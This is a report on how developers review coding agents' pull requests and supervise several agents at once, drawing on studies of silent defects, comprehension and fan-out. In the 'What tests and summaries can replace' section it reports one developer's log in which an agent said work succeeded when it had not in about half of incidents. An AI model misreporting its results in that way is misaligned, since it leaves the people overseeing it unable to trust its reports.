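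The same happens with technical rules in large projects. Davis and colleagues studied a member of their own group, an experienced engineer who spent 12 weeks using agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The law sets requirements for such systems, so the engineer knew many of the rules in advance. The engineer discovered others only when the agents' work failed in ways nobody had anticipated. When a failure looked likely to recur, the engineer added an automatic check or redesigned the system to prevent it. This is one engineer's account of their own project, and a different engineer might have foreseen more. But it suggests that developers should expect to write part of the specification after the first run, based on what they found in review.

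### Reviewing a pull request

Suppose the developer leaves out the August test. Two hours later, the agent has opened a pull request and every test passes.

The developer first needs to recall what they asked for, preferably by reading their own issue before the agent's description of its work, because a clear description can make a change sound like the one they requested. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 practitioners were shown code with what appeared to be the prompt that had produced it. Of the 14 who said they used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as documentation that explained the code, and two did both. Only checking the code against the prompt can show that the agent solved the wrong problem.

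The developer then reviews the change itself. The agent has edited only the two permitted files, so the accounting system is safe. For each edit, the developer asks which part of the task required it. One new line subtracts five hours from the time of each order. A developer who had followed the run might have seen where the five hours came from, but this one has to work it out.

The developer needs to read the agent's tests as well as run them. An agent that treats New York as always five hours behind UTC will probably make the same mistake in its tests, which will then pass even though the code is wrong.

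Looking for what the tests omit is harder, because nothing on the screen shows it. The developer can list what the correct answer depends on, such as the hour, the month and the time of year, and check which of these the tests never vary. Here, every test uses a winter date. Trying an order from 1 August takes a minute and reveals the error, but the developer has to think of it.

Finally, the developer accepts the change, sends it back, fixes it by hand, or discards it and rewrites the task. If the developer sends it back, a specific comment such as "use New York's time-zone rules instead of a fixed offset, and add a summer test" is more useful than "check the edge cases," which leaves the agent to find the case it missed the first time.

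### Why unfamiliar code is hard to check

People who write code themselves remember which alternatives they rejected and where they ran into trouble, but a reviewer has to reconstruct this from the code. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the difference with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four small errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them by reading the code.

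| | Written by hand | Written with AI chat | Not seen before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct lines among those marked as errors | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they had spotted 59% of the errors they found in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% of those they found in the code they had written with AI. Five also thought they knew where to look because of mistakes they had made while programming.

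Reviewing an asynchronous run is most like checking the unseen code, since the developer knows the task but not the solution. Participants missed a third of the errors in that code, although it was short and they knew it contained some. A real reviewer doesn't know whether the code contains errors, but can run it, which Oertel and colleagues did not allow during the search.

The chat assistant saved participants about ten minutes of programming and added only 30 seconds of searching, but that search time doesn't account for errors they never found. They didn't obviously spend the saved time on testing, as screen recordings showed about the same checks with and without AI. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with larger tasks.

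### "Looks Fine to Me"

A silent defect is an error in the agent's code that the available checks don't reveal. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how often people find such defects and what prevents them from doing so. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had realized they were checking too little only when something visibly went wrong.

In the main study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In every task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up customers' charges. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of checks before they could submit it, and the researchers told them these checks covered only basic functionality.

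Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, one task came with correct code, one with code that had a silent defect, and one with code that visibly failed the checks. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate was 28% in the first round (10 of 36) and 51% in the second (18 of 35). They readily noticed the visible failures, but the study gives no comparable rate for them because nobody could hand in code that failed the checks.

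In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 after participants saw their first-round results. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more closely related to the outcome, averaging 4.14 when they resolved the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

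Few people skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks:

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
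| Resolved the defect this way | 9 | 17 |

Two further defects were resolved outside this sequence, at least one of them by someone who read and edited the code directly.

Participants most often missed the defect because they did only generic checks that didn't expose it, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code. This happened in 23 tasks. In five others, they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

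The charges task shows why generic checks fail. The agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this defect, and neither might testing a cancelled charge, which is sensible but addresses a different risk. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. In another task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes when one began exactly as the other ended. Only one of 12 participants fixed that defect.

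Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped participants who missed it. Participants who resolved a defect also spent more of the task not typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

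More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so frequent use of agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check the agents' work.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits the way people grow complacent with a reliable machine, but the second figure comes from only six people.

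The improvement in the second round is encouraging, though it may not carry over to ordinary work. Participants had more practice by then and had just learned that some of the code they accepted was wrong. Developers rarely get such prompt feedback. The 39% is an average for six chosen defects, with rates from 8% to 75%, so it can't be used to estimate the rate in real projects. Little was at stake for participants, and one said that the tasks felt too unimportant to check closely. A developer reviewing their own project would probably care more and know more about it, but might face hundreds of changed lines instead of one function.

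### What tests and summaries can replace

Tests are good at checking known cases repeatedly. Once the August test exists, no reviewer has to remember summer time when the report code changes again. But somebody has to think of each case first. Meiklejohn merged a website redesign after 543 tests passed and the screenshots looked fine. On the live site, the main image was a black rectangle and the cards on the index page didn't respond to clicks. Getting the redesign right took five more pull requests.

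By then, Meiklejohn had added 52 automatic checks in two weeks, each in response to a particular failure. The checks worked for those failures, but other failures took their place. The agent reported that something worked when it didn't in 11 of 22 logged incidents in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second, so the share stayed at about half despite the new checks. The higher count in the second week could also reflect more work or more careful logging. This is one developer's log from spring 2026, and newer models may do better.

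A summary can help the reviewer decide where to start reading, but it is a poor substitute for evidence. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the agent explained its edits, but the students who used it still understood their code less well than those who had written more of it themselves. Asking the agent for extra tests can help if the developer then checks which requirements they cover. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants instead copied in the instructions and asked the agent to handle edge cases, leaving it to decide which cases mattered. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could point out requirements that no check has covered. They have not tested this, but it would help with the step that failed most often in their study.

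### Reading code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers may look at code differently if they think an AI wrote it. Khojah and colleagues tested this with code that people had written before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot came out. Their 32 participants each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines with planted faults. In two of the files, a label attributed certain passages to a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code can't explain the results.

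Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially complicated ones. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line passage, but made almost no difference for a simpler five-line passage. One participant said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would be suspicious of the same code from an AI.

Many participants also said they reviewed labelled code more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues doubt this, because the average distance between the points where participants' eyes rested did not change, and they take shorter distances as a sign of more detailed reading. But this measure can't rule out greater care, because someone who reads every line twice at the same level of detail would take longer without making shorter eye movements. Khojah and colleagues did not score how many faults participants found, so it is unclear whether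 the extra time improved their reviews.

The results do suggest that a label changes what some reviewers look for. Twelve participants used different criteria for labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less focused on logical errors. Silent defects like the fixed five-hour offset are logical errors, so reviewers who trust AI more might be more likely to miss them.

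### What happens to agents' pull requests

Researchers have begun to study reviews of agents' work in real projects. Many use AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests from GitHub. According to *VeeReview* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects.

In popular projects, most pull requests from agents are accepted. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that maintainers merged 61% of the 11,048 that had reached a decision. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only pull requests that someone else had reviewed or commented on, and reports acceptance rates of 61.6% for Devin, 68.0% for GitHub Copilot and 74.5% for Cursor. The data for each agent cover different periods, so these figures aren't a fair ranking. For bug fixes, *VeeReview* cites a 46% rejection rate.

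*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises several such studies, reports that pull requests made with Claude Code were merged less often than human-written ones from the same authors and projects. Larger changes were also less likely to be accepted, whichever agent made them. This is a reason to give an agent small tasks, although large changes may also be harder to get right.

Acceptance is only a rough measure of quality. Many of the rejected pull requests in one hand-checked sample had failed their tests, but others duplicated existing work or had been abandoned by reviewers. Accepted changes may have had no visible review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examines 33,596 agent pull requests created between December 2024 and July 2025. Only 39.7% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% had a formal review. However, Codex,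 Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's own account, so a developer who studies the agent's code carefully before merging it may leave no record of that review.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. But the developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while authors were the only people to examine 21.5% of human ones. The paper also cites a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time, so reviews may be getting less careful even as more pull requests receive one.

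Projects merged agents' pull requests several times faster than human ones, with less discussion. This doesn't mean they took less work to review, because the time to merge includes time spent waiting. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that information available when a pull request opens predicts acceptance well, but predicts the time to merge and the number of comments only modestly. It suggests that both depend a lot on when reviewers are available and how the team works. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their comparisons reverse under other reasonable definitions. For example, agents' pull requests receive either more or less independent review than human ones, depending on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author.

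None of these records measures how well the reviewer understood the change. A confident approval that misses a silent defect looks the same in them as a careful approval.

### Understanding and extending the code later

Developers eventually have to change the code they accept, and they may struggle if they never understood it. Balepur and colleagues tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

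The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements than the chatbot group, but knew less about their code. When shown two versions of a passage of code that did the same thing, they picked their own 59% of the time, compared with 96% for the chatbot group. They also did worse when asked what a passage was for (63% against 86%). But the two groups did about equally well at predicting what would happen if someone changed a passage (74% and 75%). Balepur and colleagues think the prediction questions may have been too easy, or the agent group may have understood how the game behaved without knowing the code behind it.

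All the students then had 20 minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well. A statistical analysis suggests that students who had used the agent started from better code but understood it less, and that these two effects cancelled out. The analysis relies partly on correlations, since the researchers could not control how well students understood their code. The students were also extending a small program they had finished shortly before, so the study is weak evidence about extending a large system months later.

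Students who accepted the agent's edits file by file scored 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. The review method may have contributed to the difference, but the file-by-file reviewers had also scored higher on the earlier knowledge test, and there were only seven of them.

Reviewing also depends on general programming skill, which developers partly gain by solving problems themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, by working on two tasks for up to 35 minutes. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, and the AI group did not finish the tasks significantly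 faster. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which is useful practice for finding faults in an agent's code.

Results varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Another four, who repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are very small, and as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes, participants chose their own approach. People who wanted to learn may have asked better questions and might have scored well anyway.

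Access to AI doesn't always reduce learning, either. The same review describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were mostly among people who had used it to explain concepts.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because developers spend less time working out what to ask. Their experiment did not test this, but a developer who leaves during the run misses the chance to learn from its errors. The developer can make up for some of this during review. Two participants in the experiment had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. They scored 86%, the highest of any group, and took only about four and a half minutes longer than those who left all the coding to the assistant.

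## Supervising several agents at once

A developer who leaves during a run can use the time to start more agents. Each agent does some of the programming but also gives the developer another task to describe, more questions to answer and more code to review. Robotics researchers faced a similar trade-off when they tried to let one person operate several robots, and developed a way to estimate how many a person could handle.

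### Fan-out

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich judge a robot by how much of its operator's attention it takes. A robot's neglect time is how long it can work usefully without attention. Its interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before it can work alone again. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy.

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the developer's time to check the result and write the next instruction. Each cycle lasts 16 minutes, and the developer is free for 12 of them. They can spend those 12 minutes on three other agents, 4 minutes each, and return to the first agent just as it needs them again. In general:

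fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Here, that is 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4. The division gives the number of other agents the developer can attend to during the neglect time, and the 1 is the original agent.

A higher fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the point where it needs help. If the coding agent worked at half the speed, its neglect time would be 24 minutes and its fan-out would be 7. But seven slow agents would complete seven stretches of work in 28 minutes, or one every 4 minutes, which is the same rate as four fast agents. At full fan-out, the rate at which agents complete stretches depends only on the interaction time. Agents that can work alone for longer increase output only if they get more done in each stretch or need less of the developer's time afterward.

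Increasing neglect time can also make interactions longer. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that could work independently for a long time if its operator described the world and the goal in formal logic. Writing the description might take so long that the operator would be worse off. A developer who spends half an hour specifying a task so that an agent can work alone for an hour faces the same problem.

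Neglect time is harder to judge for a coding agent than for a robot that stops at an obstacle. Even a robot moving quickly toward its target may be heading into a dead end. In the bug fix, the agent kept editing files and running tests after it had wrongly decided to convert the stored times. Its useful neglect time ended with that decision, although it looked busy until the end of the run.

Fan-out also depends on how long the operator thinks a robot can work alone, which *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates from how long it actually can. The robot's actual ability sets the upper limit, and the larger the gap between the two times, the further fan-out falls below that limit. If the developer in the example checked the agent after 6 minutes instead of 12, the original formula would give a fan-out of only 2.5. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated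 how many robots people could handle.

### What happens in those four minutes

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into four parts: choosing a robot, working out its situation, planning what it should do next, and turning the plan into commands. They expect the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows, so an interaction that takes 4 minutes with one agent may take longer with four. They think working out the situation probably limits fan-out the most. For a developer, the time spent on that part is resumption lag, which recurs every time they turn to a different agent.

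Software can help choose which agent needs attention, but it doesn't always choose well. Olsen and Goodrich compare the problem to a guard watching security cameras. Showing each camera in turn takes no effort from the guard, but a fast intruder may slip past. Showing the cameras with the most movement works until a windstorm, when the guard sees only waving trees. For coding agents, a display that highlights inactive agents will miss one that is working on the wrong problem. Automatic selection may also make it harder for the person to understand the situation, because they don't know why the system chose a particular robot.

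Some work also can't keep many agents busy. Two robots are enough to reach two targets, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way. Coding agents also interfere with each other when they edit the same file.

### Why fan-out is an upper limit

The formula assumes a perfect supervisor. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the assumptions: robots get attention the moment they need it, the operator is never idle while a robot needs help, and the operator always attends to the right robot. The simple version also assumes that the robots are alike and work independently.

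In the example, four agents are manageable only if they need the developer exactly 4 minutes apart. If two stop at the same moment, one has to wait, and the developer has no spare time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

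If each agent waits an average of 2 minutes for the developer, fan-out falls from 4 to 3, since 12 ÷ (4 + 2) + 1 = 3. An agent may be waiting because the developer is busy with another agent or hasn't noticed that this one needs attention.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with 12 people, most of them military officers or trainees, who each supervised four simulated drones on attack missions. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help, compared with 35 seconds when they were in a queue because the operator was busy with another drone.

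In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was 36% for people whose drones armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another group had software that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. People in this group became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed immediate attention.

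Only three people used each version of the software, so the differences between versions are uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that an operator who did nothing while a drone needed help hadn't noticed the problem, but the operator might have been working out a solution.

The correction is also debatable for queues, because the developer is working with one agent while another waits, so the formula counts some minutes twice. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* uses mathematics and simulations to reach a different conclusion. When interaction and neglect times vary, the largest team a person can manage is always at least as large as the original fan-out.

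Much depends on whether the agents can safely wait for attention. A drone that nobody is watching may fly into danger, whereas a coding agent that has finished its task usually sits idle. A developer can therefore have ten agents open without harm, but will struggle to keep them all usefully busy.

The formula can also help estimate effort that is hard to observe. An observer can time how long a developer spends in an agent's window, but can't see when the developer starts thinking about that agent. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long robots stay active and how many one person keeps going, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort. If a developer can keep only three agents busy and each has a neglect time of 12 minutes, the interaction time is 12 ÷ (3 − 1) = 6 minutes. If the developer appears to spend only 4 minutes on each agent, the other two minutes may be spent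 on delays or on remembering what the agent was doing.

### Working close to full capacity

Utilisation is the share of time a person is busy with a task. Each agent in the example takes up a quarter of the developer's time, so utilisation is 50% with two agents, 75% with three and 100% with four.

People seem to perform worse well before they reach 100% utilisation. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, describes several studies that found this. In simulations of air traffic control, Schmidt (1978) found that delays rose rapidly once utilisation reached 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that people redirecting simulated missiles did significantly worse above 70%, and a later study of drone operators pointed to the same level. By that standard, the developer could comfortably supervise two agents, but three would be slightly too many.

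Queueing theory helps explain why delays grow so quickly. In the simplest model, requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. The average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average length of an interaction, where u is utilisation, the share of the developer's time spent handling requests. That makes the average wait one interaction at 50% utilisation, three at 75% and nine at 90%. These figures are too high for a developer with three or four agents, because an agent that is already waiting can't make another request. But delays still increase faster as the developer's spare time runs out.

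In Lee and colleagues' own experiment, performance declined gradually instead of dropping at a threshold. They asked 28 students to set the speeds of simulated aircraft so that they wouldn't collide. As utilisation rose from 33% to 90%, the estimated error rate rose linearly from about 28% to 36%. Errors didn't build up from one stretch of work to the next, even though the breaks lasted only 8 to 30 seconds.

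This suggests that even short breaks help, but each trial lasted no more than 20 minutes. Utilisation also rose steadily after every break, so the extra errors may have been due to the time since the last rest. All these studies tested short decisions that people could make one after another. Reviewing code takes longer and relies more on memory, so 70% is a reasonable warning for developers but not a measured limit.

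### The review backlog

Reviewing code is often the longest part of the developer's interaction with an agent. If three agents each finish a change every 30 minutes and start their next task immediately, they produce six changes an hour. If each change takes 12 minutes to review, the developer needs 72 minutes to review an hour of the agents' work.

The developer can review five changes an hour, so the backlog grows by one. After six hours, six changes are waiting, which will take another 72 minutes to review. This assumes the developer only reviews. If they also spend 3 minutes writing each new task, they have only 42 minutes an hour left for review, and the backlog grows by two and a half changes an hour.

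The original fan-out formula gives 30 ÷ 12 + 1 = 3.5, which suggests that the developer could manage three agents. The results differ because the formula assumes that each agent waits until the developer has finished with it. Three agents that waited would each complete a change every 42 minutes, and the developer would spend 36 of those minutes reviewing. When agents continue without waiting, they produce more code, but the developer can't accept it any faster. Later changes may also build on a mistake in an earlier one that nobody has reviewed yet.

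The developer could stop the backlog from growing by cutting each review to 10 minutes, but they would probably miss more silent defects. Better automatic checks might safely reduce review time to 8 minutes per change. Reviewing would still take up 48 minutes of every hour (80% utilisation), and in the simple queueing model, each change would wait an average of 32 minutes before its review began.

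In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) makes the same argument about coding agents. Osmani compares the developer to a lock in Python that lets only one thread of a program run Python code at a time. Many agents can work at once, but the same person has to handle every change that needs judgment. Adding agents speeds up a part of the process that wasn't causing the delay, so unfinished work piles up waiting for the developer.

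Under Amdahl's law, which Osmani also cites, the part of a job that can't run in parallel limits how much faster the whole job can go. In the review example, the developer's part is 12 minutes out of 42, so the work can go at most 42 ÷ 12 = 3.5 times as fast. This equals the fan-out because both calculations divide the total time by the time that needs a person. Real gains can be smaller. Long and colleagues cite a case study in which a developer with four agents completed projects twice as fast as by working through them one task at a time.

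The argument is persuasive about one person's attention, but the amount of judgment each change needs isn't fixed. Osmani suggests having agents provide evidence that a machine can produce, such as a passing test or a screenshot, so that the developer can concentrate on the rest. A colleague can also review some of the changes. With less time spent on each change, the developer can use more agents without lowering their standards.

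### How developers run several agents

In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Half were PhD students on research internships, and the rest were engineers, senior researchers and managers. By their own estimates, they spent an average of 45% of their coding time with several sessions running, 49% with one and 6% without AI. Eight of the 14 usually ran three sessions. The most anyone had run at once in their usual setup was eight, although one person had also handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

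Participants mostly started extra agents to avoid waiting for the first one. But one participant who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it, and compared this to coding full-time again. All 14 participants described extra work to coordinate and monitor the sessions. One couldn't remember what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Another sometimes missed alerts from other sessions while absorbed in one.

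Long and colleagues grouped the participants' ways of coping into planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging. In planning, participants divided the work and often chose one main task to watch closely while others ran in the background. In isolating, 11 participants split up the code or tasks so that agents wouldn't change the same parts. One participant who had let agents overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

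Seven participants kept written logs of the work done and decisions made in each session. Ten arranged their screens to show every session at a glance, but they still missed updates when they turned away, and the small windows hid details.

Triaging is deciding which agent to attend to first. Participants usually stepped in when an agent had finished, asked a question, reported an error or taken unusually long. Questions and errors needed the quickest response but were also the signals participants missed most often. Similarly, most of the delays by Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators came from not noticing that a drone needed help.

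### An experiment with a planning and status display

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, which adds a planning screen, a log and the dashboard described earlier to a developer's existing agents. The planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and suggests an order for them. The log records and summarises what each agent does. The dashboard shows which tasks are running and highlights agents that have a question, have hit an error or have been inactive for a long time. When an agent reports that it has finished, the dashboard prompts the developer to check the result before marking the task as done.

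Sixteen Microsoft employees tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. Each worked on two small web applications, one with ParallelPilot and one without it, and had 20 minutes per application to complete six tickets (descriptions of features to build). They used GitHub Copilot both times and could open as many sessions as they wanted. Long and colleagues varied which application and which setup came first.

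| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching sessions (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed attention (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
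| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Sense of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

With the tool, participants completed tickets 63% faster, used about one more agent at their peak, and found tracking the agents easier. The changes in sense of control, success in redirecting agents, trust, and confidence about leaving agents unwatched were not statistically significant. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement, but sense of control and success in redirecting agents increased much less than noticing when an agent needed attention.

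A developer can know that an agent has stopped without knowing whether its approach is right. Nine participants found the agents' output equally easy to verify with and without ParallelPilot, four found it easier with the tool, and three found it easier without it. One participant noticed a tendency to keep moving through the plan instead of asking more questions and inspecting the work closely.

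It's hard to tell which part of the tool made the difference. Participants who reported larger improvements in planning and coordination tended to gain more in tickets per minute, while reported improvements in monitoring had no clear link to output. The planning screen may therefore have contributed more to speed than the dashboard, though a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence. A five-minute video about the tool also introduced the five strategies, so some of the gain could have come from that advice. But six of the eight people who used the tool first later applied what they had learned when working without it, which would have made the measured difference smaller.

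The larger limitation is that participants didn't have to review the code or merge the agents' changes. Long and colleagues checked that each completed ticket corresponded to a real change, but not how good the code was. If every ticket also needed a five-minute review after the agents had finished, each would take about 7.2 minutes with the tool and 8.7 without it, and the 63% gain in speed would fall to about 20%. Developers could recover some of the lost speed by reviewing one change while agents worked on others, but they would then have less time to supervise those agents.

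The short sessions also made it easier to remember what every agent was doing. The experiment shows that better displays can help people start and track more small tasks, but not how much more finished software they would produce in a normal working day.

### From enthusiasm to exhaustion

The developer Simon Willison initially doubted that running several agents would help, because reviewing the output of even one was hard enough. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) describes changing his mind in October 2025. He could still focus on reviewing and accepting only one significant change at a time, but he had found other tasks that agents could do alongside it with little extra effort from him.

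Many of these tasks left little or no code to review. An agent could test whether two libraries worked together or explain how part of an existing system worked. Willison also had agents attempt difficult changes just to see which files they modified and how they approached the problem, with no intention of keeping the code. Small maintenance jobs, such as fixing a warning from the test suite, produced code to keep, but the stakes were low. For larger changes, Willison first chose the approach and wrote a detailed specification, which made the result easier to check than code that arrived unexpectedly.

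About six months later, Willison gave a much less comfortable account in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*. Running four agents on four different problems left Willison "wiped out for the day" by about 11 a.m. Using agents well drew on all 25 years of Willison's experience. Other developers had told Willison they were losing sleep because they kept staying up to start more agents.

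These accounts are compatible. The first is mainly about adding small jobs to one main task, while the second is about working on four separate problems at once. A developer can glance at the answer to a research question and move on, but four problems that all need decisions leave no obvious time to rest. The accounts don't show that parallel work became more tiring over those six months, because the work differed and Willison didn't measure fatigue.

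Gergely Orosz reports in *New trend* that the only people he had heard of using parallel agents successfully were senior engineers. He suggests that they are used to reviewing several colleagues' work, explaining tasks and dealing with interruptions. But Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Orosz that he now ran parallel agents less often because "it's only so much my mind can review".

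Part of the strain may come from agents that the developer isn't looking at. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026) describes a constant background worry that one of them is going wrong. Osmani also has to judge separately how far to trust each agent, and to reread an agent's work after losing track of it. This would help explain why supervising four agents can be exhausting even when none of them needs anything.

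Osmani's limit is usually three or four agents, depending on how difficult and well specified the tasks are. Two agents working on new design problems can be more tiring to supervise than four making routine changes. Osmani recommends starting with one agent fewer than feels right, and using fewer when reviews become less careful. That decline may be hard to notice, since Osmani warns that accepting work without checking it properly can feel productive.

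To limit the worry, Osmani sets an end time for each session and chooses tasks to fit. For example, a two-hour session might have three agents, each with a task that takes no more than 30 minutes to review. Doing all three reviews within the session could take up to 90 minutes, leaving as little as half an hour for writing instructions, answering questions and resting. Osmani also suggests reviewing several agents' work in one sitting. This reduces switching between review and other work, but agents' questions go unanswered for longer.

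## Studies that compare workload across ways of working

Developers who describe supervising agents as exhausting are usually talking about whole working days, in which the tasks, the tools and the number of agents all vary. Experiments can hold some of these constant. Two experiments compared a coding agent with an assistant that leaves more of the work to the developer, and their results appear to contradict each other. Students in one reported less cognitive load with the agent, while the brain activity of students in the other suggested more.

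### Twenty students with Copilot and OpenHands

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared GitHub Copilot, which suggested code and answered questions, with OpenHands, an open-source agent that edits files and runs commands by itself. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked on problems of three types: collecting and analysing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, and fixing a bug in one. Each student worked on one type of problem, spending 40 minutes with each tool in random order. All the students used Copilot at least weekly, and none had used a coding agent. Chen and colleagues built the tasks from problems OpenHands had failed to solve on its own.

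| | With Copilot | With OpenHands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct solutions | 25% | 60% |
| Student's own time per correct solution | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| Total time per correct solution, including the agent's work | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

The share of correct solutions more than doubled, rising by 35 percentage points. The students' own time halved, but only because Chen and colleagues left out the time when the agent was working. They counted the minutes between the agent's last action before a message and its first action afterward, so a student who watched the agent for 15 minutes without typing was recorded as spending no time on it. The 12.5-minute figure is reasonable for someone who can do other work during the runs, while 27.9 minutes is closer to the time spent by someone who stays to watch. The averages also cover only correct solutions, which about 5 students produced with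 Copilot and 12 with OpenHands, so they compare partly different people and problems.

To measure cognitive load, Chen and colleagues had the students rate one statement comparing the two tools. The average rating was 3.95 on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring Copilot) to 5 (strongly favouring OpenHands), significantly above the neutral point of 3. One student said that using OpenHands "was like autopilot". The answers show which tool felt less demanding, but not by how much or at what point in the work.

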